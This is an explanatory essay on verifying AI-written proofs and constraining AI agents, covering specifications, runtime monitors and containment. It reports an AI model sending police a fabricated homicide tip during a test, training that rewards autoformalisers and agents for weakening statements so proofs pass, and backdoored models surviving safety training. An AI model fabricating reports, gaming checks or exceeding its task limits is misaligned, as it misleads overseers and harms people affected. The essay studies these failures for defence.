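A proof checker checks every line of a proof, however long it is. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People then need to trust only the checker, which is small and which thousands of other proofs also rely on. Leip makes a similar point about cost, since the checker and the model of the processor need careful review only once, and engineers can then reuse them for any number of programs.

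Mathematicians have also accepted some proofs that no person could check line by line. In 1976, Appel and Haken used extensive computer calculations to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines that Rocq could check in full.

This reply is convincing about the steps of a proof, but an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find a bug in the kernel instead of a proof. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now raise this possibility when someone announces a new Lean proof, and that using a separate validation tool is becoming standard. An assessor could also ask for a second, independently written kernel to check the proof, since the same false proof is unlikely to exploit bugs in both.

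The objection is stronger against the parts of a verification that no checker can confirm. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification overall, argues that people trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because other researchers had reviewed them closely and built on them, and because their developers had reputations to protect. Both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine in the old way. A person can easily confirm a bug report, but a single mistake in a definition can invalidate a claim about all possible runs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models, where a mistake can mean that a flawless proof establishes the wrong property.

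People still have to review what a proof relies on, and the amount varies widely. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's C code. The no-crash proofs need less review per program because the same short property and machine model apply to all 239 entry points. Anthropic is publishing trusted components that were previously private and has invited others to check the work.

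If each builder of payment agents writes its own formal version of the spending limit, each version may have only one reader. A standard that supplies the formula and the definition of a settled payment would give builders, assessors, banks and critics a reason to look for mistakes in the same few lines. That shared checking is close to the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs of programs could never have.

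Keles would also drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of which program they proved and what they assumed. A certificate for the payment agent might then read: "Version 2.1 of the payment software never settles more than 100 euros under one authorisation, provided that the bank takes each amount once and nobody else has the agent's credentials."

The version number matters because a proof of one version may not hold for the next. AI may solve this by making new proofs easy enough to produce with every release, much as Airbus reruns its proofs after a change. But the largest AI-written proofs are only weeks old, so nobody yet knows how much work it takes to keep them up to date for years.

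## How a proved property can miss the intended one

The trusted base includes the model of the program and the formal statement of the property, and a proof checker can't find mistakes in either. A valid proof can therefore miss what people wanted in three ways. The model may not match the code. The property may be vacuous, meaning that it holds for a reason unrelated to how well the system works. Or the property may be meaningful but not the one people intended.

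As an example of a mismatched model, suppose the payment software has an error handler that the model leaves out. When the bank takes too long to confirm a 60-euro payment, the handler treats the payment as failed and removes it from the pending total. If the bank did take the money, the agent can then spend another 100 euros. The proof that the agent never spends more than 100 euros is still valid for the model.

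The stop clause, □ (*stop* → ◇ *halted*), is vacuously true if the model contains no stop signal. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a model checker would confirm the clause even for an agent that ignores the stop button.

A property can be meaningful and still be the wrong one. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list might have the postcondition "result ≥ 0", where a postcondition is a statement that must be true when the program finishes. This postcondition isn't vacuous, because it rules out some outputs, such as −1. But a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. If every number in the list is negative, the postcondition rules out the right answer.

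### Models that do not match the code

Engineers now use language models to write formal models as well as proofs. Tolmach and Klaus warn that such a formal model is the language model's interpretation of the code and may leave out an error path like the one above. The benchmark *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI-written formal models match real systems. The AI reads the code and writes a model in TLA+, Lamport's specification language. The eleven systems range from a lock of about 200 lines to the more than 5,000 lines that the coordination service ZooKeeper uses to elect a leader among its servers.

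The benchmark tests whether the model is valid TLA+, runs, conforms to the code, and satisfies properties the benchmark supplies, such as that only one thread holds a lock at a time. To test conformance, engineers add logging to the real system and run it. In the current version, software splits the log into single steps, each recording the state before, the action and the state after, and a model checker determines whether the model allows each step.

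*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, reports that leading language models score close to 100% on syntax but average only about 46% on conformance and 41% on the supplied properties. When the developers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep its copies consistent, Claude produced essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed the syntax check and ran, but it had little to do with Etcd's code.

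A model of ZooKeeper had two errors. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both and could reach vote counts that never occur. In the model, a server also rejected messages from election rounds later than its own. In the real code, the server moves to the later round and then processes the message, so the model lacked states that the real system enters in every election.

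Omitting behaviour from the model is more dangerous for a proof than adding it. As with refinement, a proof of a trace property remains valid if the model has extra behaviour, which can only cause false alarms. If the model leaves something out, the code may violate the property in exactly the missing states.

*Specula* (2026) describes the same team's agent, which checks its models against the code and corrects them. It gets full marks on all the current tasks, much better than these averages. But full marks mean only that a model agrees with the recorded runs. In one test, the recorded runs of an operating system never used a particular way of acquiring a lock, so the benchmark couldn't evaluate that part of the model.

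Tolmach and Klaus prefer to produce the model with a translator that follows fixed rules based on a formal definition of the programming language. Engineers can prove such a translator correct, although this is a large project. If they find a faulty rule, a single fix applies to every program, whereas correcting an AI-written model fixes only that model.

### Properties that are true for the wrong reason

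Small changes in wording can make a property vacuous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a calculus theorem that a certain kind of function has a highest point. In a faithful translation, there is a point at least as high as every other point. If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "every", the theorem becomes "for every point there is a point at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements. Similarly, "there is a limit that no payment exceeds" restricts an agent, but "for every payment there is a limit that it does not exceed" is true of any agent.

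An impossible assumption also makes a theorem vacuous. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimina, an autoformaliser, which is a language model that translates mathematical prose into Lean. Kimina was given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from the assumption and the false claim became provable. When the claim contained 45 instead, Kimina correctly made *x* a real number.

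Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction and tested eight autoformalisers for it. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Each autoformaliser translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. A proof of an altered step's translation is strong evidence that the autoformaliser changed the step's meaning.

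All four autoformalisers trained specifically for the task often corrected errors silently. The one that handled correct steps best also made silent corrections most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did this much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training is the likely cause, since it rewards statements that Lean can prove. Tolmach and Klaus see a similar incentive for an AI agent rewarded when a proof succeeds, because the agent can weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

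The benchmark doesn't detect every unfaithful translation. An autoformaliser that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score, though its translations would contain almost nothing of the original.

### What "verified" meant in two experiments

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval reveals about AI-written code. They first reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates the verified program into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran the method ten times on each of the 164 short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark.

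Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification. The method's prompt included an example program with expected test results but no postcondition, and the verifier assumes such results instead of proving them. The proofs therefore covered properties such as whether the program finishes, but usually not whether its answer is right. Most of the programs were right anyway, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests.

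Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing reference doesn't by itself show that a property is empty, so the 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs. The postcondition "result = 2*x*" fully specifies a program that doubles a number, yet it mentions no predicate. A property can also refer to a predicate that is always true, which adds nothing. The 94.7% is stronger evidence, because without a postcondition the verifier has no statement about the answer to prove.

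The second experiment used the paper's own system, which accepts a program only if a postcondition refers to the specification. The system translates verified programs into Rust. On one set of programming problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed tests withheld from the system, and on another set, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. Weak specifications may have caused some of these failures, but so may errors in the translation or the tests.

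Passing the tests didn't mean the specification was right either. In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed a stricter evaluation that checks the specification as well as the code. Both experiments used a single language model, so other models may give different percentages.

### Ways to test a specification

A vacuity check changes a property so that it should fail, then runs the proof again. For the stop clause, an engineer replaces *halted* with "false", so the clause now means that no stop signal ever arrives. If the model checker confirms this too, the original result was vacuous. For a theorem with assumptions, an engineer can use a solver to look for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, as when a theorem assumes a natural number *x* with 3ˣ = 5, the theorem is vacuous.

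Some vacuous results are correct, however. The 100-euro clause requires a warning to the user after any overspend. If a model rules out overspending, this requirement is vacuously true. To test the warning, engineers have to break an assumption in the model, for example by letting the bank take a payment twice. Vacuity checks also won't catch "result ≥ 0", because some outputs do violate it.

Mutation is a broader test, in which engineers make small changes to the program or its specification and check whether the proof fails. If they change the maximum program so that it always returns 0 and the proof still succeeds, the postcondition is too weak. If they lower the spending limit in the specification from 10,000 cents to 9,999, the proof should fail, because the software is supposed to allow a total of exactly 100 euros. If the proof still succeeds, either the software is stricter than intended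 or the model leaves out some payments.

A person has to examine every undetected mutation, because some changes make no difference, such as doing two independent checks in the opposite order. Mutation also can't reveal what nobody modelled. If the model has no card fees, no small change to it will show that the drafters forgot them.

Engineers can also test a postcondition without a proof. Vempaty and colleagues used a tool called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the results would be:

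| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| result ≥ 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| result ≥ every number in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| result is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Both of the last two | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the combination defines a maximum. But if the engineer had tried only 0 and 5 as wrong outputs, the second postcondition would have looked just as good, because the method finds only the mistakes that the chosen examples expose.

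Independent review can bring in examples the first author didn't think of. For instance, two reviewers can formalise the same prose separately, then use a solver to find a case where their versions disagree. Suppose an agent spends 60 euros, receives a full refund and spends another 60. One reviewer's formula gives a total of 120 euros and the other's gives 60, which shows the drafters that they never decided how to treat refunds. If both reviewers forget card fees, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

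AI review is cheaper but so far unreliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models judged AI-written specifications for Rust programs and missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

### A false police tip and two kinds of list

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on live websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the site contained no description of the killer. Police records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

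In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Claude's instructions forbade it to buy anything, open or log in to an account, give out personal data or make a destructive submission, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Software that perfectly enforced the bans on logins, accounts and purchases would have let the tip through. The ban on destructive submissions might have covered it, but only if someone decided that wasting investigators' time counts as destructive. The report doesn't give the number of incidents Anthropic found or transcripts it reviewed, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all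 internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

Claude's instructions were a list of forbidden actions. The alternative is a list of permitted ones. If *F* is the set of forbidden actions and *A* the set of permitted ones, the two rules are:

- □ (*does*(*x*) → *x* is not in *F*), for every action *x*
- □ (*does*(*x*) → *x* is in *A*), for every action *x*

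A rule that forbids an agent from taking listed actions and a rule that permits only listed actions are both safety properties. If the drafters knew every possible action, they could get the same result with either rule, by permitting exactly the actions they didn't forbid. The rules differ in how they treat an action that nobody considered. The first allows it, and the drafters may learn of the gap only after some harm. The second blocks it, and they learn of the gap when a user complains that the agent refused something reasonable. Likewise, if an update gives the agent a new ability, such as paying by instalments, the first rule allows it at once, while the second blocks it until someone reviews it.

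A list of permitted actions still depends on how its drafters describe each one. "Submit a form" covers both searching a library's website and sending a tip to the police. "Submit a search form on one of these ten websites" is much safer, but it would have defeated the purpose of a test on randomly chosen pages. An agent that does varied work for a user must either have broad entries, which bring back the original problem, or frequently request new permissions, which the user may start to approve without reading.

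Anthropic believes that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures in its report, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic also relies on training and automated classifiers because, it says, ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. It has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

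A permitted list is more practical for payments, because the agent has only a few kinds of action and the user can name the payees. The list doesn't replace the spending limit, because payments that are each permitted can add up to more than 100 euros.

### When the standard is the specification

A builder who finds that their own specification is too weak can change it before anyone relies on it, but they can't change a published standard. An assessor compares the product with the standard's text, so an agent that exploits a gap in the text still conforms. Every certified product may have the same gap, although one correction to the standard can fix it for all of them.

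Drafters can reduce this risk by publishing tests with each clause. For the spending limit, they could include a compliant trace with payments of 60 and 40 euros, and a non-compliant trace with a payment of 60 euros, a full refund and another payment of 60 euros. They could also include a faulty design that any accepted proof method must reject, such as one that ignores pending payments. Builders who had misread the clause could then discover their mistake before paying for a proof. If the formula and an example conflicted, the drafters would know that one of the two was wrong.

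The drafters of a standard could also state the purpose of each clause in prose. It's less clear what an assessor should do with a product that satisfies the formula but defeats the purpose. If the assessor may reject it, the result again depends on one person's judgement, which a formal clause was supposed to avoid. It would be better to pass the product, record the problem on the certificate and require the drafters to respond by a deadline. Buyers would at least know about the gap while they waited for a correction.

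Vempaty and colleagues want anyone who supplies proofs of AI-written code to report more than the verifier's acceptance rate. A standard could similarly require each certificate to include further evidence, such as the results of vacuity checks and a list of the mutations that the proof did not detect. This would add little work if the tests are automatic, and an assessor could then reject a proof about a model in which the agent can't make any payments.

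If a standard listed everything a payment agent may do, builders might have to wait years for the next edition before they could offer anything new. The standard could instead require the agent to refuse any action that isn't on a list the user has approved.

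## What a runtime monitor can check and prevent

If an agent is allowed to pay only people the user has approved, a small program can check that rule while the agent runs, provided that the program receives a record of every approval, withdrawal of approval and payment. This check doesn't require a proof about the agent's language model.

### A monitor for approved payees

The program keeps each payee in one of three states: "not approved", "approved" or "violated". Everyone starts as not approved. An approval moves the payee to "approved", and a withdrawal moves them back. A payment to an approved payee changes nothing, but a payment to anyone else moves that payee to "violated", and no later event can change that. A device like this, with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, is a finite automaton. On a short trace, the monitor does the following:

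| Event | Bookshop | Hotel | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Not approved | Not approved | Inconclusive |
| User approves the bookshop | Approved | Not approved | Inconclusive |
| Agent pays the bookshop 30 euros | Approved | Not approved | Inconclusive |
| User withdraws the approval | Not approved | Not approved | Inconclusive |
| Agent pays the bookshop 10 euros | Violated | Not approved | Violated |
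| User approves the bookshop again | Violated | Not approved | Violated |

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts for a finite trace. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation can comply with the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation complies, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the rule "no payment until the user has signed in", the verdict is "inconclusive" before sign-in even if the agent has complied so far, because the next payment could break the rule. Once the user has signed in and no payment came first, the verdict is "satisfied", because nothing that happens later can break the rule. With only two verdicts, a monitor could not distinguish a rule that the agent can no longer break from one that it hasn't broken yet.

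The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore calls the corresponding states of the automaton "trap states". Software can generate these automata from temporal logic. When Bauer and colleagues did this for a well-known collection of real-world specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

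### Properties that never produce a verdict

A monitor for □ (*stop* → ◇ *halted*) would be useless because its verdict would always be inconclusive. Whatever the agent has done so far, it could still halt later, so the monitor can never report a violation. The user could also press stop again, so the monitor can never confirm that the property holds.

Bauer and colleagues use a definition by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, under which a property is monitorable after a finite trace if some continuation would produce a definite verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) distinguishes a strict version, which requires this after every finite trace, from a weak one, which requires it after at least one. The rule "the first payment goes to the bookshop, and the agent always eventually halts when told to" is monitorable only in the weak sense. A monitor can catch a wrong first payment, but after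 a correct one there is no reason to keep monitoring, because nothing it observes later can produce a verdict.

Every safety property is monitorable in the strict sense, and so are some other properties, such as the earlier mixed requirement that "the agent buys the book and never spends more than 100 euros in total". The agent could always overspend later, so a verdict of "violated" always remains possible. An agent that never buys the book also violates the requirement, but if it stays within the limit, the monitor never reports a violation. "Monitorable" in this sense means only that a verdict remains possible, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) notes that the literature contains several competing definitions. Drafters who want a monitor to catch every violation should ask for a safety property, not just a monitorable one.

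### Detecting and preventing

The payee monitor could read the bank's records each evening, but it would then detect a bad payment only after the money had gone. Alternatively, the payment software could consult the same automaton before each payment and refuse any that would move it to the "violated" state.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can prevent if it can only halt a program that is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it can't enforce a requirement that compares runs, such as secrecy. It can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later event will repair it, because the program might stop before that event. It must also make any rejection after a finite number of steps. Because of these three limits, it can enforce only safety properties.

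In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. For secrecy, a monitor can enforce a rule stricter than secrecy itself, such as "send nothing after reading a private file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

A runtime monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than ten seconds for a reply" is a safety property because it has a deadline, but halting the program doesn't enforce it, because the user keeps waiting. If the limit were ten program steps, halting would work, since a halted program takes no steps. Adding a deadline to a clause therefore lets a monitor detect every violation, but not always prevent one. A monitor can enforce the drafters' stop clause, which forbids payments and emails from two seconds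 after a stop signal, by blocking those actions. It can't enforce "Every payment gets a receipt within 24 hours", because blocking actions after a payment can't produce the receipt.

An aviation incident shows how much the difference between detecting a violation and preventing it can matter. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer was giving the right commands to the fuel pumps, but the commands never arrived. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) suggests monitoring a rule such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". A monitor could have raised the alarm when the hour was up, but something would have had to switch on the pumps to prevent the violation.

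### Holding back actions and adding new ones

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through complies with the rule. It must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves a run that already complies unchanged, which rules out monitors that block everything.

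Suppose the agent must book a flight and a hotel together or not at all. Booking only the flight breaks the rule, but booking the hotel afterwards fixes the violation, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to block every flight booking. An editing monitor can hold back the flight booking and let the agent continue as if it had gone through. It then submits both bookings once the agent asks for the hotel. If the agent never does, the monitor never submits the flight booking.

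This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite opening parts do. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. The agent's bookings fit this definition as long as the agent keeps reaching moments when every flight has its hotel. If it always started a new trip before finishing the last one, it would never reach such a moment, and a monitor that kept the bookings in order would hold them back forever.

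The monitor also has to be able to hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this can't work if the monitor needs to see the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. For the flight, the agent might need a real confirmation from the airline before it can choose a hotel, or someone else might book the last seat while the monitor waits.

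### A trusted fallback

Refusing a payment usually leaves everything as it was, but halting the software of a flying drone could make it crash. Run-time assurance addresses this by keeping a backup controller ready. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, flies the drone in normal conditions. If a monitor detects that the drone is about to leave safe conditions, a simpler, trusted controller takes over.

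The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop in the 1990s. With it, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback. ASTM F3269-21, the drone standard that Schirmer describes, applies the same idea to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify by the usual methods. The standard is a design requirement, so the builder must still specify what counts as safe.

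Suppose a drone must not cross a fence. It flies towards the fence at 10 m/s, and the fallback can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The drone covers 2 metres during the delay and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop. If the monitor acts when the drone reaches the fence, the drone will stop 12 metres beyond it.

The monitor must instead check that the distance to the fence is greater than *v*τ + *v*² / (2*b*), where *v* is the speed, τ the delay and *b* the braking rate. This condition plays the same role as the stronger invariant in the proof of the spending limit. A drone 5 metres inside the fence at 10 m/s hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A fixed warning line 12 metres from the fence wouldn't work either, because at 20 m/s the drone needs 44 metres to stop.

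The guarantee rests on three premises:

- **The monitor receives the relevant state.** If the position is wrong by 3 metres, a drone that switches to the fallback at 12 metres can end up 3 metres outside. If the monitor checks the position only twice a second, the drone can cover another 5 metres between checks.
- **A safe fallback exists.** Stopping is safe for a drone that can hover, but an aeroplane that stops in mid-air falls.
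- **The physical model is right.** If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 14.5 metres. If the untrusted controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay, it needs 13.3 metres even without wind.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe a similar rule for a car approaching a fixed obstacle, and use the theorem prover KeYmaera X for the proofs. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for a full reaction period. Otherwise, it must brake. A controller that learns by trial and error can choose freely among the permitted actions. The proof holds whatever the controller learns, because it depends only on which actions the rule permits.

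The method adds a second monitor that compares the car's actual movement with the equations in the model. If the two disagree, the proof no longer applies. The learning controller may then try any action, and it earns a reward for bringing the car's behaviour back in line with the model. This worked quickly in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

A runtime monitor can't check every assumption. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because the restart procedure for one of its instruments assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. Rushby notes that software often can't tell which components are faulty, so a monitor for that assumption would not have been feasible.

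A mistaken monitor can also make things worse. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second while its pilots were recovering from a loss of control. The rate was real, but the display system's software treated it as implausible and reset the system, which blanked the displays the pilots needed for the recovery.

### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

A neural network that looks for pedestrians can miss one without producing an error message. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested whether a monitor could catch such failures in a driving simulator. Their framework, FAME, generates monitors from rules written in signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic for quantities that change continuously, such as distance. The rule required the network's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames while an object it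 had classified as a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network used.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6%. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of them. In one case, glare from a low sun hit the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network dropped a pedestrian from its output for 12 frames. The monitor flagged this because the network had been tracking the pedestrian just before.

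In both failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator records which objects are real pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another source for that information, such as a second sensor. That source could also be wrong.

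The 93.5% detection rate comes from only 31 failures, so the true rate for such scenarios could plausibly be between about 79% and 99%. The experiment measured only detection, not whether a car that received the alarm would have braked in time.

### Evaluating a formula or asking a model

A developer can give a language model an agent's log and ask whether the agent broke any rules, without writing a formula. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares this with a method in which a language model only labels what happened at each step, such as "package 2 delivered", and an ordinary program evaluates a temporal logic formula on the labels. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into what remains to be done. For example, once the agent has picked something up, "pick it up and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down".

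The logs came from agents in three text-based simulations: truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments. The rules included "deliver package 3 before package 2" and "after opening a door, go through it in the next step". Across 40 runs, the divided method found violations most reliably in all three simulations. Even the smallest model, supplying only labels, did better than the largest models did as judges. Perfect labels didn't reliably improve the judges' results, which suggests that their main difficulty was keeping track of events over time.

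A second experiment used artificial traces and asked models only whether event A was eventually followed by event B. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the events were about 10 steps apart, and with longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule well, but they also got worse with distance when a rule had many branches.

The judges in the first experiment included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind today's best models, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes. The second experiment gave the models no tools, and a model that can run code could write the formal check itself. A formal monitor would still have an advantage for certification, because its verdict follows from the recorded events by fixed rules and an assessor can repeat the calculation. If a model just outputs a verdict that an agent complied, the assessor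 can measure how often such verdicts are right but can't derive that particular verdict from the events.

### When the monitor's input is wrong

Even a correct formal monitor gives wrong verdicts if it receives the wrong events. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, for example, sometimes arrive out of order. Ferguson and colleagues provide a logic for working out which properties a monitor can still check when messages go missing, arrive twice, swap places or contain errors. The answer depends on the property, as the two payment rules show:

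| Fault in the messages | Approved payees | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | A lost approval causes a false alarm; a lost withdrawal or payment can hide a violation | A lost payment can hide a violation |
| Repeated at once | No effect | A payment counts twice, which can cause a false alarm |
| Two neighbours swapped | An approval and a payment in the wrong order can cause a false alarm or hide a violation | No effect once both have arrived |
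| Corrupted | A wrong name can cause either error | A wrong amount can cause either error |

Builders can prevent some of these faults, for instance by numbering messages so the monitor can recognise gaps and repeats. Numbering doesn't help if the events come from a language model that has misread what happened.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their method never wrongly reports "satisfied" or "violated" as long as every label is correct. The models they tested labelled 98% to 99% of events correctly in the science simulation, 87% to 99% in the cooking one and 77% to 79% in the truck one. If each label is right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that 50 labels are all right is 36%. Many wrong labels won't affect the verdict, but because "violated" is final, a single one can leave a wrong verdict in place for the rest of a run. For this reason, they also built a version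 that restarts after each verdict.

A monitor that relies on a language model can't guarantee that every run follows the rule. It can only offer an estimate of how often the model's verdicts are right, and that estimate may not hold if someone writes text to mislead the model. Some rules, such as "always greet the customer warmly", still need a language model because no ordinary program can recognise warmth reliably. An ordinary program can check the payee rule, since the payment software already records who received each payment.

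### Predicting violations

Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations by predicting them. At each step, their system had the agent's language model generate several three-step continuations, and estimated the risk from the share that broke a rule. If the risk was too high, the system generated five new outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations, reminded the model of the rule at risk, or took the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction was to follow the rules.

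Each method was run 40 times in each simulation. Every model tested broke fewer rules with at least one of the interventions, without doing much worse at its task. The third intervention resembles run-time assurance, but its fallback is another language model, which can also break the rules.

The drone's monitor also makes a prediction, but its formula covers every movement the physical model allows, while a sample includes only some of the possible continuations. If one continuation in a hundred breaks a rule, a sample of ten will contain no violations about 90% of the time.

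*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models can help monitors anticipate events, but that building monitors and enforcing their verdicts must remain formal. When a prediction is unreliable, the monitor should discard it and go back to checking what has happened. In the payment agent, a prediction could prompt the software to ask the user about a new payee before the agent has planned a whole trip around that payee. The software would still check every payment against the list of approved payees, whatever the prediction.

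## Guarantees about an AI agent's actions that do not depend on the model

If ordinary code checks every payment against the 100-euro limit, the agent can't overspend, whatever its language model proposes. Proving this requires no facts about the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) develops this idea into a general method, treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions and proving that the software around it lets only permitted ones through.

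Moon and Varshney want guarantees that do not depend on the model because other safety methods rely on assumptions about what the model has learned. Developers can train a model to behave well, but researchers have built models with hidden harmful behaviour that survived standard safety training. Moon and Varshney would prefer a safeguard like a reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when operators lose control.

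### Typed actions and boundary events

A language model produces text. An agentic framework is the software that turns this text into actions and carries them out. Moon and Varshney require every action to belong to a fixed type, which lists the kinds of action that exist and the arguments each one takes. The payment agent's type could have three entries:

- request(payee, amount)
- settle(request number)
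- email(address, text)

If the model's text fits none of these, the framework has no action to carry out.

A boundary event is what the framework then does to the outside world, such as telling the bank to transfer 60 euros. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The safety policy restricts boundary events, so the model may propose anything at all without causing a violation:

| Action from the model | Boundary event | Settled | Pending |
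|---|---|---|---|
| request(bookshop, 60) | No effect yet | 0 | 60 |
| request(hotel, 60) | No effect (refused, over the limit) | 0 | 60 |
| settle(request 7) | No effect (refused, no such request) | 0 | 60 |
| settle(request 1) | Transfer of 60 euros to the bookshop | 60 | 0 |
| request(hotel, −500) | No effect (refused, not a positive amount) | 60 | 0 |

Moon and Varshney represent the model in a proof with a standard device called havoc. The program calls a procedure that has no body, and the verifier must assume that the procedure could return any value of the action type. The proof therefore holds whether the model is confused, following instructions that an attacker placed on a web page, or trying to overspend.

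### The theorem and its proof

The hand proof of the spending limit already covered any sequence of requests. Containment verification also covers what leaves the system, which may differ from what the system records.

The method uses a simple abstract model of the rules and a concrete model of what the implementation does. Both accept the same actions. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) determines whether a step is acceptable, given the state before it (*s*), the action (*a*), the boundary event (*e*) and the state afterwards (*s*′). If *s* is the total settled so far, the policy could require that after a transfer of *y* euros, *s*′ = *s* + *y* and *s*′ ≤ 100.

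The proof also needs one relation that pairs matching states of the two models and another that pairs matching events. Three conditions must hold:

- **R1:** The two starting states match.
- **R2:** Whenever two states match and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, so that the two events match and the two new states match.
- **R3:** In every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

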